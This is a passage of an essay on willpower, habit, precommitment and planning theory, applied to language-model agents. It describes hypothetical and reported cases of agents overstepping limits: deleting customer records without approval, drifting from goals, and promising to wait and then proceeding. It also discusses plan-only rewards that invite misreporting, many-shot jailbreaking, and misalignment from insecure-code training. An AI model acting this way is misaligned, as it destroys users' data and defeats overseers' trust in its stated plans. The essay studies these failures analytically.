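Haas describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Quentin Huys and colleagues that found a milder form of this effect. People moved a cursor towards pictures of mushrooms to collect them, or away to discard them, and earned or lost 20 cents depending on the move. They separately learned to associate certain patterns with gains or losses. The researchers then put these patterns behind the mushrooms, although the patterns had no bearing on the right move. Patterns associated with gains inhibited moves away from a mushroom even when moving away paid, and patterns associated with losses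 inhibited moves towards one even when approaching paid.

### Options that drop out of view

A reflex can also interfere with planning by keeping people from considering some options. In another experiment by Huys and colleagues, people planned routes of two to eight moves among six squares, where each move won or lost money. They tended to stop considering a route once it included a large loss, even in the two groups where doing so lowered their earnings. Some also carried over lessons that no longer applied. Over 90% accepted a small loss with two moves left, when it led to a large gain, but about 40% still accepted it with one move left, when no gain could follow.

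Haas uses this "pruning" to explain a famous case from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who gives in to temptation at a college dinner and calmly takes two portions of an ice cream dessert. On Haas's account, the appeal of the ice cream removes the alternative from consideration, so Austin can give in without being in a frenzy.

Haas also applies the idea to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 26 of 40 people went on to give what they believed was the strongest electric shock, many of them in visible distress. The prospect of confronting the experimenter may have pruned the option of stopping. When two experimenters disagreed aloud about whether to continue, 19 of 20 participants stopped. Pruning could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that participants now had an authority on their side.

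The coding agents that "fixed" bugs that no longer existed behaved somewhat similarly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told that it could leave the code alone, it did so much more often, although it noticed that the bug was gone about as often as before. Without being told this, it may not have considered doing nothing. But nobody has shown that a reflex ruled out that option, and training on tasks that always required a change would have the same effect.

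### Objections to the three systems

Zina Ward, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, argues that a habit can defeat deliberation without any weakness of will. Someone who sets out for a friend's birthday party but drives to work on autopilot is absent-minded. Ward's argument counts against an example in Haas's dissertation. The neuroscientist David Redish, visiting a city where he used to live, turned towards his old home instead of his hosts' house and noticed only after another turn. Haas calls this weakness of will, but Redish did not think the turn was wrong when he made it.

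The distinction matters less for overrides, which require only that the plan is in force and available to the agent. An agent that deletes records without deliberating, with "ask the manager first" still in its context, has overridden its plan even if no part of it judged the deletion wrong.

Agnes Moors, in the same discussion, doubts that habits explain much human behaviour. Researchers usually test for a habit by making its reward worthless. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for a reward, which the researchers then paired with a noxious substance. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, while rats with long training continued, as if the result no longer mattered. But Moors cites five failed attempts to produce such habits in people. Someone who keeps eating when full may be doing so to reduce stress, in which case the food still has value for them. Moors therefore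 explains most weakness of will as a conflict between two goals, each of which the person pursues by weighing likely results.

The rat experiment suggests a test for the agent that cleans up customer records. Just after the agent lists the duplicates, a researcher could tell it that the company will erase the whole database that night, which makes deleting duplicates pointless. If the agent still deletes them without asking, the deletion probably doesn't depend on whether it is useful. Following Moors, the researcher should also check whether the agent has another goal, such as completing the task as written, by telling it that the task has been cancelled.

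Haas's account predicts that habits will cause the most trouble in familiar situations where one important detail has changed. Li and colleagues found this pattern when they edited one field in customers' records. Fast models that had read the change correctly often kept to the old action. However, these models chose without writing any reasoning, so the result is no evidence that habit overrode a separate deliberative system. A single system that had learned mostly from ordinary records would make the same mistake.

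### Which part is the agent?

If several systems compete, we need to know whether the agent is one of them or all of them together. Otherwise we can't tell whether a person who gives in to temptation has been defeated or has just changed their mind.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people identify with some of their desires and not with others. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to have the craving. An addict who gives in to the craving acts on a desire they do not want to act on. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and it is unclear why it should count as what the whole person wants. Watson instead distinguished what people want from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so.

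Watson's reply is especially relevant to language models. An agent can easily write "I would rather not be so hasty", but the same model produced both that sentence and the hasty action. What the agent favours across many situations, when it has no task to finish, would be better evidence of something like values.

Christine Korsgaard rejects the Combat Model, in which reason and passion fight and the winner determines what the person does. If the person is whichever side wins, nobody acts against themselves, and if the person is always reason, it is unclear why what passion causes counts as the person's action. She prefers the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato, where a person is related to reason and appetite as a city is to its citizens. Appetite makes proposals, reason decides on them, and an action belongs to the person when it results from this procedure. What appetite causes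 on its own is not the person's action, just as a country has not gone to war because one soldier crosses a border on a whim.

A constitution of this kind suits the agent with the customer records better than a contest between its parts does. The agent would propose a deletion, the manager would approve it and the software would carry it out. A deletion without approval would be unauthorised, however strongly the model favoured it. But Korsgaard is describing how a person becomes a unified agent, and an approval step outside the model would not unify anything inside it.

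In *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind*, Chandra Sripada separates a deliberative motivational system from an emotional one to explain how willpower can resist a person's strongest desire. If only the deliberative system exercises willpower, it may seem that the person doesn't. Sripada answers that almost every action comes from only part of a person's psychology, and that an action can belong to the whole person if it reflects their overall commitments.

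In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas objects that Sripada has no rule for choosing between the systems. Without one, Sally might decide both to eat a slice of pie and not to eat it, and try to do both. Once Haas adds such a rule, people always act on the desire that is strongest after the systems have competed, so they cannot resist it. They can still resist *very strong* desires, and they do so best by understanding how the competition works and arranging it to their advantage.

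### Lapses without a foreign force

In all these pictures, something the agent doesn't identify with pulls it off course. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou calls this the "foreign force" view and argues that it misses many ordinary cases. Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, illustrates her argument with a philosopher who has 30 days to write a paper and has just bought a video game. Where A ≻ B means that he prefers A to B, his preferences run in a circle:

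30 days of play ≻ 29 days of play ≻ … ≻ 0 days of play ≻ 30 days of play

Each day he prefers one more day of play, since a single day makes little difference to the paper. If he always acts on that preference, he plays for 30 days and writes nothing, which he regards as unacceptable. He could avoid this by planning to stop after ten days, but he reconsiders the plan on day 11 and again on day 12. Every preference he acts on is his own. Andreou concludes that he is in control of himself but manages himself badly, like a boss who keeps interfering with a sound plan.

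Williamson accepts that this kind of micromanagement happens but thinks a foreign force is still at work. In Williamson's view, someone who makes plans should assess desires by how they fit those plans. From that viewpoint, the philosopher can endorse liking the game but not the urge that makes him break his plan on day 11. Andreou (2024) discusses this reply in *Self-Control and Planning* and calls the foreign-force view "off base" in the cases she has in mind.

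If an urge is foreign because it leads someone to abandon a good plan, Williamson's reply describes the lapse without explaining it. Andreou's explanation also applies easily to AI agents. The agent with the customer records might decide to check one more table before emailing the manager, and then another. Each check improves the list, but the deadline passes with no email sent. No single step requires a strong trained response, because the agent fails by reopening the plan too often. More deliberation at each step could therefore make the problem worse.

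### A planner on top of older instincts

In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander suggests that AI systems could be divided in a similar way. He starts from the human experience of fighting one's instincts to keep to a long-term plan. The "I" in this struggle, he thinks, may be a planning module that developed on top of older instincts. An AI might develop in the same order, with early training giving it quick reflexes for its tasks and a planner emerging later. At first the planner would be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to rely on the reflexes. With more training it should rely on the planner more, but it might still defer to its reflexes in some situations.

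Alexander says he does not know how true this story is. If it is true, agents should override their plans most often where a habit formed before they could plan well, and less often as training continues. There is some evidence of improvement. In the simulated stock market, for example, newer models showed practically no drift under pressures that had made older ones drift. But a single system could also improve this way by getting better at using everything in its context.

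A sharper test would use the order in which a model learns. Researchers could save copies of a model throughout its training and record when it acquired each habit and when it began to make useful plans. They could then give the finished model plans that conflict with early and late habits of equal strength. If the early habits overrode its plans more often, the result would favor Alexander's account. But language models learn from human text, which contains plans and reflexes side by side, so there may be no clear point at which planning begins.

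### Surface, character and prediction

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, divides a chatbot's behaviour into three layers. The surface layer is stock responses to particular cues, like a waiter who replies "you too" when a customer says "enjoy your meal". Under it is the character, a stable pattern that makes some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others, just as a novel's earlier chapters make it unlikely that its wizard will dismiss magic. The deepest layer is the model's general ability to predict text, which can produce many other characters.

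Kulveit bases this account on long experience of talking to language models, particularly Claude, and offers it as psychology rather than a description of their internal mechanisms. It suggests that an agent could abandon its plan in two ways. A cue such as a list of duplicates might trigger a surface response before the careful character has much influence, though Kulveit expects the character often to correct such responses as the context becomes richer. But a long context can also overwhelm the character. A prompt with many invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions can get a model to answer one too, because the predictive layer continues the pattern.

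Surface lapses should therefore become rarer as an agent receives more relevant context, while lapses from the predictive layer should become more common as it accumulates examples of the wrong behaviour. The experiments on goal drift support the second prediction, since a long record of trading for profit seemed to encourage more such trading. But a single model without layers would show both effects if it responded to both the meaning of a plan and the frequency of past actions.

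### The Assistant as a character

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea of a character further in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. On this view, the language model is like an author, and the Assistant's beliefs and goals belong to the character rather than the author.

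The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. The models also began to express wishes to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that slipping security holes into someone's code is evidence of a malicious character, so the training made the Assistant more malicious in general. Nearly the same training examples didn't have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, because writing such code on request is just following instructions.

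Suppose developers reward an agent for runs in which it promises to wait and then goes ahead anyway. If training teaches only a response to a cue, the damage should be limited to situations with that cue or similar ones. If the persona model is right, the agent would also learn that the Assistant breaks promises, and it might become less reliable in unrelated tasks or more willing to lie. Adding "you may proceed without waiting for a reply" to the training prompts should prevent much of this wider damage. Developers could test this by training with and without that sentence and comparing the results.

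The persona model can also explain an override without assuming the character is dishonest. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one that is knowledgeable and one that says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions. An agent might similarly combine an assistant that always asks before deleting with one that gets things done. Its promise to ask and its deletion without asking would then both come from a single inconsistent character rather than two agents.

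Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. They describe a range of views:

- On the "shoggoth" view, which takes its name from a fictional monster, the language model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant.
- On the "router" view, the model has a simple mechanism for switching personas, and this mechanism can serve a goal that none of the personas has.
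- On the "operating system" view, the model is more like a simulator with no goals, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

Each of these views gives a different cause for an override. A shoggoth could break the Assistant's promise for its own purposes. A router could replace a persona that meant to wait with one that never promised anything. On the operating-system view, the broken promise would come from the Assistant's character or from a flaw in the simulation.

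One experiment shows how hard it is to decide between them. The researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin came up heads and one it disliked if it came up tails, then had the model complete *the user's* sentence about how the coin had landed. In one version, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions, it systematically favoured the result that led to the better task, while the same model before its later training typically gave the two results nearly equal probabilities. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. That could mean that the language model itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes.

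### Preferences as rival subagents

Other recent work in AI safety treats each preference as a subagent competing for influence. A preference is inactive until a situation concerns it, and the more prominent it becomes, the more it influences the next action. A preference that loses may remain active. For example, a vegan who eats chicken to please their family might feel guilty and later give money to an animal charity.

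In the customer records example, the agent might have one preference for finishing the task and another for respecting the manager's authority. A long list of duplicates makes the first more prominent, and a message from the manager strengthens the second. If the agent deletes the records anyway, its preference for respecting the manager's authority should lead it to compensate, perhaps by asking for approval more often afterwards.

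If an agent became more careful after an override, that would not settle whether it has conflicting parts, because its context would contain the mistake, and people often write more carefully after making one. A researcher could test this by removing the deletion and any mention of it from the context. If the extra care disappeared, the record of the mistake had produced it. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so a defeated preference could affect later calls only through the context. The idea of subagents is also still informal, and it can explain any behavior if researchers can add a new preference after every surprising action.

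### The single-policy alternative

The alternative to all these proposals is that an agent has one policy, π(a | c), which gives the probability of each action a in each context c. On this view, an override happens when the policy favours the trained response in that context despite the plan, and involves no contest between parts of the agent.

Behaviour in one context cannot decide between these views. Suppose an agent does have two parts, with policies π₁ and π₂, and that w is the share of control that the first part has in context c. Their combined policy is

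π(a | c) = w(c) × π₁(a | c) + (1 − w(c)) × π₂(a | c).

If the agent deletes records without approval 40% of the time, it might have two parts, one that always deletes and has 40% of the control, and one that always waits. Or each part might have half the control, with one deleting 70% of the time and the other 10%. A single policy with a 40% chance of deleting would look the same.

A theory that divides an agent into parts is useful when the same part explains behaviour in many contexts and researchers can change that part without changing everything else. Research on animals offers some support for such a theory. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* cites brain-lesion studies suggesting that the habitual and deliberative systems can work in isolation. In language models, the closest evidence comes from research, described by Marks and colleagues, on a version of GPT-4o that training had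 made broadly misaligned. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature in the model's activations increased the bad behaviour, and weakening the feature suppressed it. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

That is evidence for a reusable trait inside one model, but it doesn't show that the model contains a rival agent. The persona model doesn't need a rival agent. On the strict operating-system view, it is a single-policy theory, and the Assistant's character is a summary of how the policy varies across contexts. A single policy explains the overrides and drift that researchers have measured so far as well as competing parts do, with fewer assumptions.

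Evidence for a separate impulsive part would have to come from an experiment like the lesion studies. Researchers could look for a component of the model that is active when an agent deletes records without approval, and then suppress it. Suppose the agent also stopped sending unapproved emails and making unapproved purchases, but wrote plans and carried out approved deletions as well as before. A theory with parts would predict this result, while the idea of a single policy alone would not. If suppressing the component stopped only the unapproved deletions, or made the agent worse at everything, there would be little reason to call it a part of the agent with its own aim.

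## Conflict between earlier and later selves

Someone decides in the morning to have one glass of wine at a party and has five that night. They may have wanted one thing in the morning and another in the evening, and acted each time on what they wanted then, which doesn't require two rival parts within them. Psychologists, economists and philosophers describe such cases as a conflict between earlier and later selves, although these "selves" are the same person at different times.

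### How a closer reward reverses a preference

Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, traces many of these reversals to the way people and animals value delayed rewards. If a reward of size A is D days away, its present value V is roughly

V = A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.2, and someone can have $50 or, six days later, $100. On the day the $50 becomes available it is worth 50, while the $100 is worth 100/2.2, or 45.5, so the person takes the $50. Ten days earlier, the $50 was worth 50/3, or 16.7, and the $100 was worth 100/4.2, or 23.8. The person would then have planned to wait. Only the date has changed. With these numbers, the preference switches one day before the $50 arrives, when both rewards are worth 41.7.

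Impatience alone doesn't produce the reversal. Economists traditionally assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay:

V = A × dᴰ

If d is 0.88, $100 in six days is worth 46.4, so this person also takes the $50. But they already preferred the $50 ten days earlier, when it was worth 13.9 and the $100 was worth 12.9. Each extra day of delay multiplies both values by 0.88, which leaves their order unchanged. The passing of time therefore never makes an exponential discounter abandon a plan, though they may still be rash.

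Experiments on several species fit the hyperbolic formula, but among adults making financial choices, exponential curves fit about half of them better. Ainslie replies that these people probably discounted hyperbolically as children and then learned to compensate. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute with evidence from adults. Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, thinks Ainslie gives discounting too much weight as the problem willpower has to solve, and points out that animals rarely face choices that differ only in timing.

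Appetite is another possible cause. Sexual arousal, for example, makes people prefer sooner rewards, even when the reward is money. Ainslie accepts this but doubts that arousal explains ordinary procrastination, or impatience about payments that are months away.

### Willpower as a prediction about oneself

Ainslie distinguishes two ways of resisting a temptation that is already present. Suppression means keeping one's attention off the temptation or refusing to weigh it again, which takes effort and tends not to last. Resolve means treating the present choice as a test case for many similar ones. He compares suppression to a legislator refusing to let opponents of an unpopular measure speak, and resolve to attaching the measure to a popular bill.

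Suppose the person with k = 0.2 will face the same choice five times, ten days apart, and has to decide now for all five. The table gives the present value of each reward.

| When the $50 is available | $50 | $100 six days later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| In 10 days | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| In 20 days | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| In 30 days | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| In 40 days | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Total | 89.4 | 107.4 |

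The larger rewards are worth more in total when the choices are bundled, even though the smaller reward is worth more when today's choice is considered alone. Bundling would not help the exponential discounter, who prefers the $50 in every pair.

In ordinary life, though, people can make the five choices one at a time. Taking $50 today and $100 every time after that is worth 111.9, more than the full bundle of larger rewards. Ten days later, the same reasoning will favour taking the $50 again. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma between one person's successive selves. Each self wants a comfortable retirement and would rather all of them saved than none, but prefers to leave the saving to the others. This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which a series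 of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

Ainslie's solution is that people use what they do today to predict what they will do later. Someone who takes the $50 now has less reason to believe they will ever wait. In the example, suppose that waiting today guarantees waiting on the other four occasions, while giving in today carries some risk of giving in every time. Waiting is then the better choice once that risk exceeds about 20%.

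Today's choice can affect later ones by changing what a person expects to do. A dieter who eats a chocolate loses some confidence in the diet, and so has less reason to refuse the next one. This answers the possible objection that today's choice is only a sign of later ones, and that avoiding a bad sign doesn't improve the future.

People can still allow themselves exceptions, such as a cigarette on their birthday, if the exceptions are too rare and distinct to become a general excuse. But the method can also lead people to give up in some situations. A student who fails to speak up in class may decide "I can't talk in class" and stop trying, so that another failure doesn't undermine their courage elsewhere.

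In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) tested bundling with 252 adults who made hypothetical choices between $500 now and $1,000 later. The money came in one payment, or in three or nine instalments, with the total unchanged. People accepted longer delays when the money came in instalments, and the longest delays with nine instalments. On average, the results were close to the hyperbolic formula's predictions.

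A single choice settled the whole series in that experiment, so the participants never had to resist temptation again. Two experiments covered in the systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* come closer to Ainslie's idea. Some participants chose separately each time, but the researchers suggested at the start that the first choice would usually predict the rest. These participants were more patient than those who heard no such suggestion, though less patient than those who had to choose for the whole series at once.

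### A planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, model a person as one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. The doer in period t controls that period's spending, cₜ, and cares only about the satisfaction Zₜ that the spending brings in that period. The planner cares about V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), which depends on the satisfaction of all the doers, but can't spend anything directly.

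Suppose someone will earn $100 in each of three periods and can borrow without interest. Left alone, the first doer borrows the later $200 and spends all $300, leaving nothing for the other two doers. The planner can limit the first doer to $100 with a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or leave the doer free to choose but use guilt to make spending less enjoyable. Guilt also makes the spending that the planner approves of less enjoyable, so the planner adds more only while the gain to later doers outweighs the loss to the present one.

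Shefrin and Thaler compare this with a bank owner who hires a loan officer. Interviews may reveal what a credit score misses, and the officer may interview as well as the owner. But the officer doesn't keep the profits and may become careless, so the owner may rely on the score alone, or let the officer decide only borderline cases. A rule can therefore be worth having even though it discards useful information. This explains why people joined Christmas savings clubs that for many years paid no interest.

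The planner exists alongside every doer, so the model also includes conflict at a single moment. This is necessary because a change of preference alone doesn't show which preference should prevail. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner. If he shops at three, he can't work out which to buy just from the change in his tastes. But it makes sense for a diner to phone in his order in the afternoon if he recognises that hunger and the smell of food always bias him towards ordering too much.

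### Ulysses at the mast

Phoning in the order is a mild form of precommitment, which means restricting one's options in advance so that a later impulse can't take effect. The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

Precommitment needs little willpower once it is in place, but it still binds people when they have a good reason to change course. If Ulysses's ship had caught fire, the crew would have had to judge whether his shouts to be untied were a legitimate exception. Shefrin and Thaler note that such exceptions are hard to define in advance and that outside help can be expensive. Andreou adds that people may have trouble finding a suitable device, and that procrastinators can put off setting one up.

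People who make a binding commitment may also be binding others. Jon Elster, the social theorist who made Ulysses a standard example in this field, came to doubt that constitutions are mainly a way for societies to bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors only ever try to bind others. Elster finds this too stark but close to the truth, and points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

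Bratman argues that the ropes let Ulysses manage himself successfully over time, but not govern himself. On his account, people govern themselves over time only if they also do so at each important moment along the way, by acting on what they stand for at that moment. While the Sirens sing, the ropes determine what Ulysses does, regardless of his own view.

### Keeping a plan after preferences change

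Andreou explains why a commitment can look pointless when nothing external holds a person to it, as at a party. If the person still prefers what they committed to, the commitment is redundant, and if they now prefer something else, keeping it seems irrational.

Suppose that in the morning the person would most like to go to the party and have one glass, would next prefer to stay at home, and would least like to go and have five. After the first glass, they will prefer five to one. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling this:

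- A naive chooser goes to the party expecting to stop at one glass and has five.
- A sophisticated chooser foresees this and stays at home.
- A resolute chooser goes, has one glass and leaves, despite now wanting more.

The resolute chooser does best by the morning's preferences, and needs no device to prevent further drinking. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends this kind of choice and describes the plan as a fair bargain between a person's successive selves. Bratman objects that a bargain needs two parties who can respond to each other. By the evening, the morning self is gone and cannot reward the evening self for keeping the bargain or punish it for breaking it.

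Another, more general objection is that the evening self can agree that being resolute is a good policy and still ask why it should follow the policy tonight, when doing so seems worse. Andreou suggests that this conflict may arise because we judge the policy as a whole but the action moment by moment. If we judge both in the same way, she argues, our judgments about what is best no longer conflict.

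### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the hardest problem for resolute choice. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

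You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You know this now, so you expect not to drink, and if you expect to change your mind, you don't really intend to drink. The contract excludes tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

Kavka concludes that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. An intention depends on reasons for the action, much as a belief depends on evidence. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to actually drink it.

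A resolute chooser can answer that drinking is part of the best available plan. Someone who reliably carries out such plans becomes a millionaire and has one bad day, while a person who can't form the intention gets nothing. David Gauthier's condition for rational commitment supports the same answer, because it compares the results of making a commitment with those of making none. But drinking the toxin in the afternoon makes the resolute chooser ill for no benefit, whereas the party-goer at least protects their health. An argument for keeping resolutions seems too broad if it also implies that people should drink the toxin.

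### Later regret

Bratman uses regret to separate the two cases. A party-goer who has five glasses will regret it the next day, when their judgment shifts back, whereas you will have nothing to regret if you take the million and don't drink the toxin. Expected regret therefore gives the party-goer a reason to keep their resolution but gives you no reason to drink the toxin.

But at the party, the person thinks both this morning's judgment and tomorrow's are mistaken, and may reasonably ask why tomorrow's mistake should count against what they think now. Also, someone who gives in to a habit and gradually comes to approve of it may never regret it, but that doesn't make giving in the first time wise.

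In his later work, Bratman suggests that the party-goer might also care, while at the party, about governing their own life over time. Drinking more than one glass would break the link between the morning's plan and the evening's action. If they care enough about keeping that link, they will favour stopping at one glass overall, even at the party. Bratman distinguishes this concern from a bare wish to be consistent, which he considers mere tidiness. He also rejects past sacrifices as the reason to keep the plan, since the party-goer may have given up nothing since the morning.

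This makes willpower compatible with governing oneself, but not in every case. Bratman accepts that other concerns can outweigh self-governance over time. On this account, someone who cares little about such self-governance has little reason to stop at one glass.

### Habits of not reconsidering

Richard Holton argues that temptation can distort people's judgment once they reopen the question of whether to keep a resolution, so it is rational to develop a habit of leaving the question closed. A tempted person can then keep the resolution without judging that it is still best, as when the party-goer keeps to one glass without weighing it against five. Ainslie classes this as a sophisticated form of suppression and compares it to the advice of Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, to avoid even imagining sinful acts.

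Such a habit must let people change their plans when they learn something unexpected. Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne, whom Ainslie cites, say people should keep a plan if it was rational to adopt it and they have learned nothing unexpected that would have undermined it. A call from a babysitter would count as unexpected, but the wish for more wine doesn't, because the person foresaw it in the morning. The toxin puzzle remains a problem for this rule. If it was rational to form the intention to drink the toxin, you learn nothing new by the afternoon, so under the rule you should drink it.

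In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) raises the more damaging objection that people can violate a decision without reconsidering it. He describes deciding to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He then answers a few emails, gets coffee, reads a chapter, reformats the bibliography and checks Twitter. Each step seems to be part of the work or only a short break from it. When class is about to start, he has written only one paragraph and a footnote, though he never changed his mind about writing.

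This is possible because a decision to write doesn't settle exactly which actions count as writing. Similarly, parents who have decided to stop yelling at their children may tell themselves they are only raising their voices. A habit of not reconsidering doesn't help, because the person isn't tempted to reconsider. Schwenkler also distinguishes this from akrasia, since at each step the person may sincerely think what they are doing is fine.

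### How far this fits language model agents

An agent may choose differently when it acts than when it planned, because its context has changed in between. When the agent with the customer records writes its plan, its context contains little more than the user's request. By the time it could delete anything, the context also contains forty duplicates. The agent resembles the diner who smells the food more than it resembles the person choosing between $50 and $100, although it needs no appetite for its context to affect its choice. Nobody has shown that a language model's impatience grows as a reward gets closer, in the way Ainslie's formula describes.

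A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing an agent the same list of duplicates and asking what it will do in one step, five steps or twenty. If agents chose to wait when the deletion was many steps away but not when it was the next step, delay itself would matter. If their choice depended only on whether the list was present, the context would be the cause.

In one respect, the idea of successive selves fits an agent better than a person, because each call to the model has the plan only as text from an earlier call. Bratman compares a person's planning over time to several people acting together, and mentions cathedral builders, who continue the work of earlier generations but can't influence them. An agent's calls are related in a similar way, except that they all use the same model. Given the same context, they would have the same probabilities for what to do next, so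 a later call doesn't have lasting interests of its own that oppose the planner's.

Ainslie's account of resolve fits AI agents less well, because it requires someone who expects to lose future rewards they care about, and nobody has established that agents have such a stake in keeping their plans. Other parts of the account do fit. A model's choice in one session is good evidence about its choices in similar sessions, because the same parameters produce them all. Lapses can also encourage more lapses, since agents tend to imitate the earlier actions in their context. Telling an agent to treat each deletion as a test case for later ones might therefore help even if the agent has no such stake. A researcher could compare this instruction with a plain reminder of the same length to see whether the idea of a test case adds anything.

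An agent that writes a plan in one call and carries it out in others roughly resembles Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doers. However, each doer cares only about its own period, while the calls that carry out an agent's plan need not have separate goals, and training may have rewarded the run as a whole.

The toxin puzzle has a closer parallel in training. Kavka's billionaire can detect a real intention, but a developer who rewards careful-looking plans can read only what the model writes. If the reward depends on the plan alone, the model can earn it by writing "I will wait for approval" whatever it does next. Rewarding the plan only when the model carries it out would be like paying the million only after the person drinks the toxin, which would remove the puzzle.

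The idea of regret is harder to apply to AI agents, because there may be no later model call that reviews a run after it ends. An apology that an agent writes at a user's request is weak evidence of regret, and the regret that matters will be that of the manager who loses the records.

Holton's defence assumes that a person can leave a question closed. A language model has no equivalent way to do this, because it computes new probabilities for every token. Training could still teach a model to follow its plans without writing new arguments about them. Schwenkler's objection would then apply to vague plans, since an agent told to "ask before deleting anything important" could delete all forty records as unimportant without reconsidering the instruction. The instruction "Wait for the manager's reply before any deletion" leaves less to the agent's interpretation.

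Precommitment carries over to AI agents most easily, because an external constraint, like the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, works whatever the agent is thinking. But a developer or user usually sets the constraint for an AI agent, as Ulysses did for his rowers when he blocked their ears. By Bratman's standard, an agent that waits for a manager's reply only because it can't use the delete tool isn't governing itself, but the restriction still protects the customer records until the manager replies.

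## Building commitment into an agent

Long before language models existed, engineers had to decide how firmly a machine should keep to its plans. A robot that replans whenever something changes gets little done, while one that never replans keeps heading for a room after someone has locked the door. Their designs kept an agent's plans, its test for when to reconsider them and its choice of the next action in separate parts of the program. In a typical language model agent, one model handles all three.

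### Reactive robots, planners and hybrids

Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, criticized earlier planning systems for overcommitment. In most of those systems, one part constructed a plan and another executed it. They explain that the first part worked out the entire course of action before the robot moved, to ensure that the steps would achieve the goal. This works only if the world stays as the planner assumed. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, thought that following a plan without checking that each operation had its intended effect was acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings.

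The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and did without a central planner. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots built from independent activities that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action. One activity might steer away from nearby obstacles while another heads for open space. These robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. A purely reactive robot has no plan to abandon, but something a person said on Monday can't make it hold back on Tuesday unless it can still sense some trace of the message.

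*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) lists how each kind of design tends to fail. Reactive systems fail when the same observation calls for different actions depending on something the system can't observe. For instance, a database with forty duplicates looks the same whether or not the manager has approved their deletion. Systems that plan first can act on stale plans or miss the deadline because they plan for too long. Hybrids use a fast layer for immediate control and a slower one for goals and replanning. They fail mostly where the layers meet, for example when it is unclear which layer has authority.

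Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System was an early hybrid. It stored its beliefs, its goals, a library of ready-made procedures, and the procedures it had adopted as intentions. It could start on a procedure before working out the details, and could change its goals and intentions in response to new events. Georgeff and Lansky tested it on Flakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, in a space station scenario that combined navigation with emergency tasks.

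A language model agent is also a kind of hybrid, but its work is divided awkwardly. In many robots, a fast layer keeps the machine safe while a slow layer plans. A language model agent uses the same model for both the careful plan and the hasty trained response, and its only separate layer is the harness, which exercises no judgement.

### The filter and its exceptions

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned Bratman's account of intention into a design for artificial agents. They started from the fact that thinking takes time, and the world can change before the agent has finished.

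In their architecture, a means-end reasoner generates options for filling in the agent's existing plans, and an opportunity analyser generates options in response to changes in the environment. A compatibility filter then checks every option against the existing plans. The agent compares the compatible options and chooses among them. It normally discards the incompatible ones without evaluating them.

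The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than full deliberation. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time or place. A filter that simple will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" when it lets through options that conflict with the plan, and "clogged" when it blocks options that don't.

Since no plan can anticipate everything, the design also includes a "filter override mechanism", a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option incompatible with its plan. This is a deliberate exception rather than a lapse, and the agent may still decide to keep its plan.

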